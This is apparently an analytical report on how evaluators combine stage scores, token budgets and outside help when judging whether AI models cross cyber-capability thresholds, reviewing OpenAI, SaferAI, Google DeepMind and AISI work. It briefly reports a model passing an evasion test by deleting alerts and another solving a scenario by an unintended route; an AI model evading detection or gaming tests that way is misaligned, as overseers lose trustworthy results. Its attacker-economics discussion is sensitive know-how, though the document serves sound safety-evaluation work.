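AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) reports tests that AISI and Irregular ran with much higher token limits than usual. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the limit added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate.

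AISI gives the example of a model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. The token limit doubles about 4.6 times over that range, and the score rises by about 5.4 points per doubling. At that rate, the model would miss a 20% threshold with 2 million tokens but reach it with about 14 million.

Even at the 50-million-token limit, an average AISI run cost about $10, and every run cost less than $60. Sixteen average runs would cost about $160. The cost of computing therefore doesn't justify assuming that an attacker gets only one attempt, though another reason, such as the risk of detection, could.

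Irregular proposes measuring *cost per success*, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This tends to fall as the budget per run grows and then rise again, because long runs spend money on attempts that have already gone wrong. If runs costing $1, $5 and $20 succeed 2%, 25% and 30% of the time, the costs per success are $50, $20 and about $67. An attacker who can restart freely would choose the $5 runs, but an evaluator who tested only at that budget would miss the 30% success rate. AISI suggests using the budget with the lowest cost per success to avoid overspending, but this is less suitable if the threshold is based on the most a model can do.

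A small token budget affects long tasks most. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) found that the number of tokens needed to solve a task rises with the time a skilled person would take. No model tested completed "The Last Ones" with a budget below 30 million tokens. A limit of 10 million could therefore produce high scores on isolated skills and zero on the whole attack, even if the model had all the necessary skills.

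The same analysis estimates each model's *80% time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes 80% of the time. For the most capable models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14. An eight-hour threshold would give opposite verdicts at the two budgets. The 14-hour figure is less certain, because AISI had earlier reported that the longest task in this suite took 12 hours.

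A higher spending limit also helps some models more than others, so a ranking can depend on the limit. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) tested models on Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges. DeepSeek v4 Flash scored 76.1% when they counted only successes that cost up to $0.80, and 86.4% when they allowed $2.10, so it would cross an 80% threshold only at the higher limit. GPT-5.5 gained less because most of its successes cost less than $0.80.

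### Reading a score near the threshold

If a model's success rate is still rising when the budget runs out, the measured score is a lower bound on what it could do with more computing power. On AISI's 71 capture-the-flag tasks, McFadyen and colleagues found that all ten models they examined were still improving at 50 million tokens. They measured the rate of improvement at the limit as:

(score at the full budget − score at half the budget) ÷ log₁₀ 2

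The result is the gain in percentage points for each tenfold increase in budget, and the team treated anything below one point as weak growth. Suppose a model scores 43% at 25 million tokens and 46% at 50 million. The formula gives about 10 points. If that rate continued, the model would reach a 50% threshold at about 126 million tokens. The curve might flatten first, so the evaluator has not shown that the model crosses the threshold, but cannot rule it out either.

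If the score at half the budget had been 45.9%, the growth rate would be only 0.3 points, and it would be easier to defend a verdict that the model missed. Even then, the curve may have flattened because of the test software rather than the model. McFadyen and colleagues used one simple set-up throughout and warn that better tools or a different use of the same budget might raise the scores.

An evaluator can instead divide the budget among several fresh attempts. On five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, ten shorter attempts solved more on average than one long attempt with the same total budget. On the three benchmarks that involved work in a persistent environment, as a cyberattack does, the gain was small and appeared only at large budgets. The comparison did not include the cyber tasks, so an evaluator whose model scores just below a cyber threshold would need to test both one long attempt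 and several shorter ones.

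## Allowing for an attacker who can replace the weakest stage

An attacker whose AI model is weak at one stage can sometimes get through it another way. The attacker can use a different technique, such as stealing a password instead of exploiting a flaw, or get outside help from a person, tool or paid service. Using a different technique changes how the evaluator calculates the model's own score for the stage. Outside help replaces that score with the helper's, so the result no longer describes the model alone.

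### Another technique for the same stage

SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, has published rules for stages with several techniques. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) describe attacks using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour. The catalogue has 14 *tactics*, which are goals such as getting into a network, and lists *techniques* for achieving each one. A tactic corresponds roughly to a stage. Where the team divides a tactic into techniques, it applies one of three rules:

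- **AND:** the attacker needs every technique.
- **OR:** any one technique is enough, and the attacker can try them all in the same attack.
- **CHOICE:** any one technique is enough, but the attacker can try only one.

Suppose two techniques have success rates of 0.4 and 0.3. If they are independent, OR gives 0.4 + 0.3 − (0.4 × 0.3) = 0.58. The paper gives no formula for CHOICE, so the evaluator must decide how the attacker picks. An attacker who always picks the better technique succeeds 40% of the time, and one who picks at random succeeds 35% of the time.

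The next table puts this stage in an attack with two other stages, each scored at 0.9.

| How the attacker uses the two techniques | Stage score | Minimum for the attack | Product for the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries both (OR) | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Picks the better one (CHOICE) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Picks at random (CHOICE) | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.28 |

The model crosses the 0.45 threshold under both AND rules if the attacker can try both techniques, and under neither rule if the attacker can try only one.

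Many attacks fall between OR and CHOICE, because a failed first technique sometimes alerts the defenders. If an attacker starts with the better technique and gets a second try with probability *q*, the stage score is 0.4 + (0.6 × *q* × 0.3). When *q* is 0.5, the score is 0.49.

An attacker who knew in advance which technique would work on each target would need only one try to succeed wherever either technique works, so even CHOICE would give 0.58. However, both techniques may fail against the same well-defended targets, in which case OR could give as little as 0.4.

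### Why SaferAI treats every tactic as necessary

Murray and colleagues use OR and CHOICE only within a tactic. They join the tactics with AND, so failure at any one tactic ends the attack.

The team considered building a full attack tree, with alternative routes, for a typical network of each kind. They decided against it because one network would not show how AI's effects vary between networks, data on specific set-ups is sparse, and experts would have had to estimate too many probabilities. Instead, they went through the 14 tactics for each scenario and kept only those whose failure would defeat the attack. The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), also advises modellers to avoid steps whose outcome would send the attacker down a different path. The tactics in each scenario are therefore all necessary partly because the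 team selected them on that basis.

For example, the team's scenario of a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized company leaves out persistence (keeping access over time) because a fast attack may not need it. It also leaves out evasion because the scores for other tactics already reflect the risk of detection, and scoring evasion separately would count that risk twice.

To combine the tactics, the team uses a *Bayesian network*, a diagram in which arrows show which quantities affect the probability of others. The AI's benchmark score is at the top, with arrows to the tactics. The chance of completing the attack is:

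P(success) = P(*s*₁) × P(*s*₂ | *s*₁) × P(*s*₃ | *s*₁, *s*₂) × …

*s*₁ means success at the first tactic, and the vertical bar means "given". Because the scores are conditional, the tactics need not be independent. An attack that is still under way must have passed every earlier tactic, so the experts only had to assume success at the tactic immediately before. Within a tactic, however, the OR formula assumes that the techniques are independent.

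Experts may find it hard to account for everything an earlier success implies. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, report that most current risk models assume their parameters are independent, which they say is rarely justified. Checking the assumption quickly becomes laborious, since five parameters have ten pairs that might be correlated and ten have 45.

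Before adding any AI, Murray and colleagues give the ransomware scenario nine uncertain tactics, with success rates from 0.5 to 0.9. The minimum of these rates is 0.5 and the product is 0.064, so the group would complete about one attack in 16, even though it succeeds at least half the time at every tactic.

The scenario requires the group both to steal data and to encrypt it. This may understate the danger, since the paper notes that the well-known ransomware group Cl0p increasingly steals data without encrypting it. The chances of success for the six tactics common to both goals multiply to 0.104. The remaining chances are 0.765 for stealing the data and 0.8 for encrypting it. If the attack needs both, its chance of success is 0.104 × 0.765 × 0.8 = 0.064. If either is enough and the two are independent, the chance is 0.104 × (1 − 0.235 × 0.2), or about 0.10. An attack that achieved only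 one goal might earn the group less but would still do harm.

### How SaferAI estimated the effect of AI

The study has nine risk models, ranging from phishing by an amateur to espionage by a leading state. Each estimates yearly damage by multiplying the number of attackers, the number of attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage per successful attack.

Nine cybersecurity experts estimated how AI would change these factors, but only for the ransomware scenario described above. They considered hypothetical AI systems that could solve progressively harder tasks from Cybench or BountyBench, a benchmark built on real software flaws. After a group discussion, they revised their estimates. For the other eight models, the team used five simulated experts, copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 whose instructions gave them different professional backgrounds. A human expert checked the simulated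 estimates for implausible values.

The team then ran a *Monte Carlo simulation*. They drew a random value for each factor from the range an expert considered plausible, multiplied the values, and repeated this many times to get a range of possible damage.

In seven of the nine models, the best AI available in October 2025 increased the expected damage, and an AI that could reliably solve every task in the two benchmarks increased it further. In the other two, espionage and ransomware against large companies, expected damage fell with the 2025 AI. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated experts, which predicted that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers and gave narrower ranges than the original estimates.

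None of the four factors explained most of the increase across the models. Among the tactics, AI helped most with getting into the network, running malicious code and causing the final damage. In the detailed results, moving between machines and gaining higher privileges were also among the most affected tactics.

For the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower, and they predicted much smaller increases in total damage. The two groups therefore agreed most closely on the probabilities, which the AND rules use, but neither group's estimates have been compared with the results of real attacks.

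Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions and consider the results more suitable for comparisons, such as which defences to strengthen first. An evaluator can use the study's structure without adopting its probabilities.

### A person takes over the weakest stage

In December 2025, GPT-5.2-Codex scored 0.79 and 0.80 on two skills in Irregular's tests and 0.49 on the third, evasion. An attacker who needs all three skills could hire someone to handle evasion.

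| Who performs the last stage | Last-stage score | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| A moderately skilled person | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| A highly skilled person | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| A person who never fails | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.63 |

With the highly skilled person, the attack crosses a threshold of 0.5 under both rules. The moderately skilled person changes the verdict only under the minimum rule. For the product to reach 0.5, the helper would need a score of at least 0.5 ÷ (0.79 × 0.80), or about 0.79.

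The weakest stage is usually the best one to replace. If the highly skilled person took over the 0.80 stage instead, the product would rise only from 0.31 to 0.35 and the minimum would stay at 0.49. Even perfect help with the last stage would raise the product only to 0.63, still below a threshold of 0.7.

The calculation assumes that the helper can pick up exactly where the model stopped. If the handover is itself a stage with a 0.85 chance of success, the product falls from 0.57 to 0.48, just below the threshold.

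Evasion is also difficult to hand over by itself, because an attacker has to stay unnoticed while doing everything else. The helper might have to do all the work inside the monitored network. If the helper scored 0.9 on both network operation and evasion, the product would be 0.9 × 0.80 × 0.9, or about 0.65. The attack would then be more likely to succeed, but the model would contribute only one stage.

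A threshold's wording may rule out some kinds of help. OpenAI's first Critical condition requires the model to work without human intervention, so an evaluator testing for it should not replace a failed stage with a person's score. It is less clear whether the condition allows a purchased tool. Google's cyber threshold concerns the help a model gives to attackers, so an evaluator applying it has to consider what those attackers can already buy.

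### What attackers buy and what they do by hand

Recent investigations suggest that attackers often get help with the first stage, entering a network. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reviews the breaches that Mandiant, part of Google Cloud, investigated in 2025. Attackers entered through an earlier compromise in 30% of ransomware cases, up from 15% in 2024, and in 10% of all intrusions.

These figures do not show how often attackers paid for access. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) describes groups that break into many organisations and sell the access or hand it to others. Google Cloud's *Announcing M-Trends 2026* (2026) reports that such groups are bypassing underground markets and working directly with the groups that carry out the rest of the attack. An evaluator who looked only at market listings could therefore underestimate how much access is available.

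Kutscher reports that the median time between the first intrusion and the handover to a second group also fell, from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group increasingly installs the second group's tools during the first intrusion. An evaluator would need a good reason to assume that many handovers fail for attackers with such partners.

Buying access to a target doesn't necessarily help with the weakest stage. In SaferAI's ransomware model, getting in has a 0.6 chance of success and running malicious code has a 0.5 chance. If a ransomware group bought access that always worked, the product would rise from 0.064 to 0.107, but the minimum would stay at 0.5.

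Murray and colleagues had already allowed for some purchases in that model. They set preparation at 100% because a group can buy or download exploit code and get the ransomware itself from a criminal service for about 20% of each ransom. By contrast, they describe gaining higher privileges, moving between machines and finding backups as slow manual work. This suggests that attackers can buy the early stages of an attack more easily than the middle ones, though the estimates draw on sources of varying age and quality.

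Some methods of entry also depend on live interaction. Voice phishing, in which the attacker tricks someone over the phone, accounted for 11% of the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025, while email phishing fell from 14% to 6%. A model that scores low on this kind of deception could still help a group that has a persuasive caller.

A criminal business may be limited by something other than technical skill. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), a study of how cybercriminals use AI, describes coding as a fairly marginal skill among them. For businesses that sell criminal services, logistics, administration and organisation matter more. Hacking tests could therefore miss some of the most useful help a model gives.

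It may also be getting easier to hire people for simple tasks. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) examines a marketplace, launched in February 2026, where AI agents can hire people through software. The marketplace reported 539,000 registered workers within two weeks of launch. But the study covers tasks in the physical world, and a large supply of people for errands does not mean skilled intruders are easy to hire.

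### What the model adds

An evaluator who may replace any stage can make every model look dangerous. Suppose a model scores zero at all three stages, and the evaluator assumes that a person would have a 0.9 chance of success at each. The minimum becomes 0.9 and the product 0.73, so the attack crosses a threshold of 0.5 even though the model does nothing.

Hiring help costs money, so it is not always worthwhile. In the earlier example, hiring the highly skilled person raised the product from 0.31 to 0.57, or about 26 extra successes per 100 attempts. If the person charged $20,000 per attempt, each extra success would cost about $77,000. Murray and colleagues estimate that a technically successful ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized company brings in $165,000 on average, after allowing for the 70% of victims who do not pay. Hiring would be worthwhile for such an attack, but not for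 one that earned $50,000.

Skilled help is also scarce. If the attacker could get it for only half of all attempts, the average product would be 0.44, below the 0.5 threshold. Reaching the threshold would require help for about 73% of attempts. This scarcity matters more for a verdict about large numbers of attacks than for one about a single severe attack, since a determined attacker might need to find only one helper.

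Much of this help was available before AI. Kutscher does not consider the breaches of 2025 a direct result of AI, so the trade in access does not depend on AI. The companion methodology paper estimates *baseline risk*, the risk without AI, and then the *marginal risk* that AI adds. An evaluator can do the same with stage scores by calculating the attacker's best result with and without the model, allowing the same outside help both times.

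The next table does this for three attackers. The novice scores 0.4 and 0.3 on the first two stages and hires someone who scores 0.9 on the third. The skilled group scores 0.85, 0.85 and 0.9 and uses the model only where it does better than the group's own members. The third attacker hires people who score 0.9 on every stage.

| Attacker and model | Product without the model | Product with the model | What the model adds |
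|---|---|---|---|
| Novice, model scoring 0.79, 0.80, 0.49 | 0.11 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Skilled group, same model | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0 |
| Hired team, model scoring zero | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0 |

All three attacks cross a threshold of 0.5 when the attacker has the model. If the threshold were instead an increase of at least 0.2, only the novice's attack would meet it. The minimum rule gives the same pattern, with an increase from 0.30 to 0.79 for the novice and none for the others.

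However, a model can increase the danger without raising the chance of success. The paper's ransomware scenario has ten groups, each making 200 attempts a year. Each attempt has a 0.064 chance of success, and each success causes about $0.8 million in damage, for a total of about $102 million a year. If AI did enough of the manual work for each group to make 400 attempts, the damage would double to about $205 million, but the minimum and the product would stay the same.

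AI can also make an attack affordable to more people. Rodriguez and colleagues argue that the main cyber danger from advanced AI is that it could greatly reduce the cost of stages that have been slow or expensive or have required great skill. Suppose an attack costs $100,000, of which $60,000 goes on finding a flaw. A model that cut this to $6,000 would reduce the total to $46,000. An attacker with $50,000 could then afford the whole attack, including paying people to perform the remaining stages.

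All these comparisons need a baseline, and Jackson and colleagues warn that baselines are becoming harder to measure. As attackers use AI in less obvious ways, fewer attacks will be known to have been carried out without it. Evaluators may have to recruit participants and compare their performance with and without a model. Murray and colleagues relied mostly on data from the previous two or three years, which they believed predated attackers' wide adoption of AI.

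If evaluators use present-day attackers as the baseline instead, they may miss a gradual increase. Suppose three successive models each raise an attacker's chance of success by 0.1, and the threshold is an increase of 0.2. None would reach the threshold when compared with attackers who already have the previous model, but the second would reach it and the third would exceed it when compared with attackers who have no AI.

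## What rules developers have used to reach their cyber verdicts

From December 2025 to May 2026, OpenAI used a version of the minimum rule to decide whether a model might have High cyber capability. It ran three benchmarks, each with its own pass mark, and a high score on one could not make up for a low score on another. Its verdicts on Critical, the higher threshold, have depended more on whether a model could break into real software. Google DeepMind has developed a method based on what attacks cost, and Anthropic sorts cyber capabilities into tiers.

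### GPT-5.2-Codex stays below High

OpenAI's three benchmarks were professional capture-the-flag challenges, CVE-Bench and Cyber Range, one for each skill it considers necessary for High. In December 2025, OpenAI said that excelling on all three was necessary but not sufficient for High. GPT-5.2-Codex had the company's best capture-the-flag result so far, a success rate of 87% on CVE-Bench, and passes in 8 of 11 Cyber Range scenarios.

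OpenAI's leadership and its Safety Advisory Group, which reviews such results, decided that the model was not consistent enough to be rated High. OpenAI measured consistency with CVE-Bench, and its security experts considered the vulnerabilities in that benchmark relatively straightforward to find. OpenAI argued that a consistent pattern of even occasional mistakes is incompatible with cyber operations on the scale that High describes.

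Under OpenAI's rule, the record capture-the-flag score could not make up for the mistakes on CVE-Bench, whereas it could have if an evaluator had averaged the three results.

### Why passing insufficient tests triggered safeguards

In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex matched its predecessor on capture-the-flag, scored 90% on CVE-Bench and passed 12 of 15 Cyber Range scenarios. OpenAI reported that it was the first model to meet all of the company's *canary thresholds*, the benchmark pass marks that signal possible High capability. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had High capability, but applied the High safeguards as a precaution because it could no longer rule it out.

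OpenAI still described the three benchmarks as insufficient. This is consistent with its verdict, which did not require proof that the model was High. If every High model would pass all three benchmarks, a model that fails one cannot be High. A model that passes all three may or may not be High, and OpenAI chose to apply the safeguards in that case.

Under this rule, the evaluator is less cautious in drawing conclusions about models that fail than about models that pass. If a model is High and has an independent 0.9 chance of passing each of the three benchmarks, its chance of passing all three is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.73, so the evaluator would wrongly rule out High 27% of the time.

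OpenAI also did not require a model to succeed in external tests of whole attacks before rating it High. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of Irregular's multi-stage scenarios, so a rule that required solving at least one would have kept it below High. The next model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, solved 5 of 11.

### What the results imply about the pass marks

The text of OpenAI's system cards gives no numerical pass marks for the cyber benchmarks, although the company does give them for biology. For example, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares the model's score on a laboratory troubleshooting test with a mark of 36.4%, the 80th-percentile score among experts.

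An outside reader can still estimate the CVE-Bench mark. OpenAI ran 34 of the benchmark's challenges three times each, or 102 attempts in total. GPT-5.2-Codex missed the mark with 87%, or 89 successes, and GPT-5.3-Codex met it with 90%, or 92 successes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 Thinking scored lower than GPT-5.3-Codex on CVE-Bench but still met every canary threshold. If OpenAI used the same numerical mark for all three models, it must have been 90 or 91 successes.

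GPT-5.2-Codex would then have fallen short of the threshold by one or two attempts out of 102. Chance could easily explain a gap that small, because a model with a true success rate of 90% would score 87% or less about one time in five if the attempts were independent. However, OpenAI may have changed the threshold between models or judged consistency partly from the kinds of mistakes the models made.

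The other two marks are harder to estimate. GPT-5.3-Codex met the capture-the-flag mark with the same result as GPT-5.2-Codex, which therefore probably met it too. GPT-5.4 Thinking met the Cyber Range mark by passing 11 of 15 scenarios, so that mark can't have been above 73% when OpenAI assessed the model. OpenAI did not say whether GPT-5.2-Codex had missed it.

### How new scenarios changed the Cyber Range scores

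OpenAI added four scenarios to Cyber Range in February 2026. GPT-5.2-Codex failed all four, so its result fell from 8 of 11 to 8 of 15 although the model had not changed. In May, OpenAI published results for only 13 scenarios, leaving out two that all the models in the next table had passed.

| Model | Original 11 scenarios | Expanded set of 15 | Reduced set of 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 9 (82%) | 9 (60%) | 7 (54%) |
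| GPT-5.2-Codex | 8 (73%) | 8 (53%) | 6 (46%) |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 10 (91%) | 12 (80%) | 10 (77%) |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 10 (91%) | 11 (73%) | 9 (69%) |

Some of these figures are recalculated from the published results for each scenario. With an illustrative pass mark of 70%, GPT-5.2-Codex would pass on the original set and fail on the expanded one. GPT-5.4 Thinking would pass on both sets and fail on the reduced one. A percentage pass mark therefore keeps its meaning only while the scenarios stay the same. An evaluator who changes them should rerun earlier models and set the mark again.

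OpenAI gave GPT-5.2-Thinking a combined pass rate of 47% (7 of 15), although its table shows no result for that model on the four new scenarios. The model passed 64% of the 11 scenarios that had results. GPT-5.2-Codex's eight passes include a scenario that it solved by an unintended route, which OpenAI later closed. Without that pass, it would also have scored 7 of 15 on the expanded set.

Under OpenAI's rule, one missed threshold is enough to keep a model below High. GPT-5.2-Codex had already missed the CVE-Bench threshold, so the new scenarios didn't affect its verdict.

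### If evading detection were a separate requirement

OpenAI's third skill is consistency that lets an attacker scale up the damage "and/or avoid discovery", so a model can qualify without being good at avoiding discovery. An evaluator who thought every High attack had to go undetected would add evasion as a fourth requirement.

The following illustration, which is not OpenAI's view, applies that stricter rule to GPT-5.3-Codex. In the published results, the model failed EDR Evasion, a Cyber Range scenario that required it to learn a network's detection rules and avoid setting off too many alerts. If this scenario alone measured evasion, the model would score 0 on the fourth requirement. Its minimum would also be 0, so it would stay below High however well it did on the other three.

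GPT-5.4 Thinking failed the same scenario, so it would also have stayed below High. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 passed it and all but one of the others. Under the stricter rule, GPT-5.5 would have been the first model to trigger the High safeguards, in April 2026 instead of February.

One scenario is weak evidence for such an important requirement. If the evaluator also counted the Firewall Evasion scenario, which GPT-5.3-Codex passed, the model's evasion score would be 0.5, and the verdict would depend on the pass mark. An evaluator who counted GPT-5.3-Codex's first success at EDR Evasion, when it deleted the alerts, would pass the model on all four requirements.

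### How the rule changed after February

OpenAI kept the three-benchmark rule for several months, then replaced parts of it as models reached the top scores on the tests. The table shows the results behind each verdict.

| Model | Capture-the-flag | CVE-Bench | Cyber Range | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex, December 2025 | Best so far | 87% | 8 of 11 | Below High |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Matched GPT-5.2-Codex | 90% | 12 of 15 | Treated as High |
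| GPT-5.4 Thinking, March | Met the mark | Below GPT-5.3-Codex | 11 of 15 | Treated as High |
| GPT-5.5, April | Near the maximum | Slightly above earlier models | 14 of 15 | High, not Critical |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May | Between GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5 | Between GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5 | 10 of 13 | Treated as High |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | 96.7% on a harder set | Slightly above earlier models | Not listed | High, not Critical |
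| GPT-6 Astra, September | Retired | Retired | Not listed | Critical |

OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 Instant, a faster and less capable version of GPT-5.5, as High because its results closely matched those of GPT-5.4 Thinking, which the company also treated as High. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 Instant at a higher reasoning effort than users would get, to measure the most it could do.

Comparing each model with an earlier one needs no numerical pass mark, but the standard can drift. Suppose a model counts as a close match if it scores within three points of the last model treated as High. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% on CVE-Bench, so the next model could qualify with 87%, the score that had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High, and the one after that with 84%. This would tend to put too many models over the threshold. Comparing every new model with the same reference model would prevent the drift.

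By July, OpenAI listed only two benchmarks for High in its assessment of the GPT-5.6 models: CVE-Bench and a new capture-the-flag set. The set had 63 challenges that GPT-5.3-Codex had rarely solved, even with a lot of computing power. The list no longer included Cyber Range, which had tested end-to-end automation. Under a minimum rule, removing a required test can make High easier to reach but not harder, if the other tests and their pass marks stay the same. Using more difficult capture-the-flag challenges could make High harder to reach.

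OpenAI also stated its conclusion more firmly than it had in February, when it said only that it could not rule out High for GPT-5.3-Codex. It reported that the two smaller GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, "do reach our High threshold".

### How OpenAI ruled out Critical

To rule out Critical, an evaluator has to show that a model meets neither of two conditions, one about exploiting unknown flaws in hardened systems and the other about novel attacks from start to finish.

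A threshold that a model can meet through either of two conditions is harder to rule out than either condition alone, because the model must fail both. If an evaluator is 90% confident that a model fails the first condition and 90% confident that it fails the second, their confidence that it fails both could be anywhere from 80% to 90%. It would be 81% if the two judgements were independent.

OpenAI's main test for Critical was VulnLMP, in which a model spends days looking for exploitable flaws in widely used software. In its preview of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI named the Chromium and Firefox browsers among the targets. The model found promising flaws, including some it could partly control, but did not turn any of them into a complete working attack.

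These repeated failures at the most severe level are strong evidence that the model doesn't meet the first condition, which requires exploits "of all severity levels". The failures could still reflect the limits of the test set-up, and OpenAI acknowledged that benchmark thresholds can't capture every way of using a model or combining it with other tools.

VulnLMP provides less evidence about the second condition. OpenAI cited GPT-5.5's limited success in finding and exploiting new flaws as evidence that the model could not carry out novel attacks from start to finish. That inference holds if a novel attack needs a new flaw. But an attacker might combine known flaws and stolen passwords in a new way, and a model that was good at this could do badly on VulnLMP. To check for this skill, an evaluator would need to test whole attacks on hardened networks.

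For GPT-5.6 Sol, some evidence of that kind came from AISI. OpenAI reported that the model completed "The Last Ones" in 7 of 10 attempts. It never completed "Doing Life", a range with extra protections such as antivirus software on every machine, though it reached step 21 of 23 in three of ten attempts. Repeatedly getting that close to finishing is much weaker evidence of inability than failing early would be.

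OpenAI did not run the same rule-out test on Terra and Luna. It reasoned that if Sol was not Critical, they were not either, because they were smaller and scored lower on tests such as capture-the-flag. This reasoning is sound if Sol is at least as good at every relevant skill, since lowering a model's scores cannot raise its result under the minimum, product or substitution rules. A lower score on one benchmark does not show that Sol is at least as good at every skill.

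### Astra reaches Critical

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capabilities. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and expert judgement. As with GPT-5.3-Codex, it acted before it was certain. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training.

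On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. It did not say which of the two conditions the model had met. The published evidence supports the first condition much more directly than the second, mainly because of two tests that OpenAI's experts supervised.

In the first test, Astra had to break into a widely used browser. It had the source code, standard research tools, web access and up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. After 29 hours it had a working attack, but the experts found that the browser build lacked some of the protections in the public release. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the public release, which took another 12 hours. In the second test, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened operating system and used one to gain full control from an ordinary user account within 12 hours.

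The next table compares the published evidence with each part of the first condition.

| Requirement | Evidence for it | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Find unknown flaws and build working exploits | Astra did both against the browser and the operating system | OpenAI withheld the details while the flaws might be unpatched |
| Hardened, real-world critical systems | The browser attack worked on the official release, and the operating system was in a hardened configuration | Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target |
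| Many systems | Astra also exploited unknown flaws in databases, phones and other software | OpenAI does not say how many hardened systems are enough |
| All severity levels | Both expert-led tests ended in severe compromises | OpenAI does not list results by severity |
| No human intervention | The experts gave no technical ideas or directions | They noticed the missing browser protections and asked for a second attempt |

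The biggest doubt is whether Astra can defeat "many" hardened targets. The two expert-led tests show that it can defeat some, which an average score on easier tests could not show. But two successes don't show how often it would succeed against others. OpenAI also tested Astra on 22 pieces of software similar to those in its internal systems, nearly all with previously unknown flaws, and it succeeded on 10. These included file-reading programs and other components that OpenAI does not rely on as its main defence, so the result is clearer evidence of breadth than of success against hardened systems.

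Irregular's finding does not necessarily contradict OpenAI's, because the two tests used different targets and set-ups. Irregular reported that Astra exploited a browser's JavaScript engine with the *sandbox*, a barrier that contains such attacks, switched off. A full compromise would also have required escaping the sandbox. In OpenAI's test, Astra completed both stages. An evaluator who treated Irregular's result as a full browser compromise would be ignoring the requirement that both stages succeed.

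There was less evidence for the second condition. A browser exploit is usually only part of an attack, and Astra's results on Irregular's multi-stage scenarios do not settle whether it can devise novel strategies against hardened targets. Its success on AISI's Zero Energy range is stronger evidence, but that range has no human defenders, and a successful run does not by itself show that the strategy was novel.

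OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published when the company released Astra on 3 September, also describes only the first condition in its summary of the verdict. Since either condition is enough, the verdict does not depend on the evidence for the second.

By then OpenAI had retired capture-the-flag and CVE-Bench because the best models scored near the maximum. It had also replaced VulnLMP with newer benchmarks and expert-led tests. The verdicts on GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra therefore come from different sets of tests, although both sets included attempts to break into a browser.

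### Google DeepMind's costs and Anthropic's tiers

Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind use a bottleneck analysis, which combines evidence based on how far a model reduces the cost of an attack. Under this approach, a model can matter even if it helps with only one stage, whereas under OpenAI's three-benchmark rule, a model with only one of the three skills would stay below High.

Costs also combine differently from success rates. The costs of the stages in a route add up, and an attacker with several routes can choose the cheapest. Suppose an attack has three stages that cost $5,000, $60,000 and $15,000, for a total of $80,000. A model that made the first stage free would reduce the total by about 6%. One that halved the cost of the second stage would reduce it by 37.5%, to $50,000. If that model always failed at the other two stages, the minimum and product of its success rates would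 both be zero.

The saving matters less if the attacker has a cheaper alternative. If another route to the same goal already costs $45,000, reducing the cost of this one to $50,000 does not make the goal cheaper to reach. A model that cut the cost of the second stage to $6,000 would bring the total to $26,000 and make this route the cheapest. The third stage, at $15,000, would then be the new bottleneck.

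A low success rate can still mean a large saving. Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded in about 6% of attempts in one group of skills. If each attempt cost $10 and failures had no other cost, the average cost per success would be about $167. That average would be misleading if the successes all came from a few tasks or if failed attempts alerted defenders.

Flynn and colleagues concluded in 2025 that the AI models of the time were unlikely, by themselves, to give attackers breakthrough capabilities. That verdict was about what models would add to attackers' existing abilities, and Google words its cyber threshold the same way. To apply the threshold, an evaluator would still have to estimate the expected harm from lower costs, for example by estimating how many more attackers could afford the attack.

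If an assessor used numerical scores with tiers like those in Anthropic's compliance framework, the choice of rule could affect the result at every boundary. Suppose a middle tier began at 0.3 and a top tier at 0.5 (these boundaries are illustrative, not Anthropic's). A model with stage scores of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.5 would score 0.32 under the product rule, which is in the middle tier, and 0.5 under the minimum rule, which is in the top tier.

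## Choosing and defending a cautious rule in a safety case

A developer that concludes its model is below a cyber threshold may have to defend that conclusion to regulators, outside reviewers or its own executives. It can do so with a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, 2026) notes that industries such as aerospace, nuclear power and car-making have long used safety cases. An *inability argument* is a safety case based on the claim that the model cannot do the dangerous thing. The evaluator has to infer that inability from a set of test scores, so the rule for combining them should be cautious.
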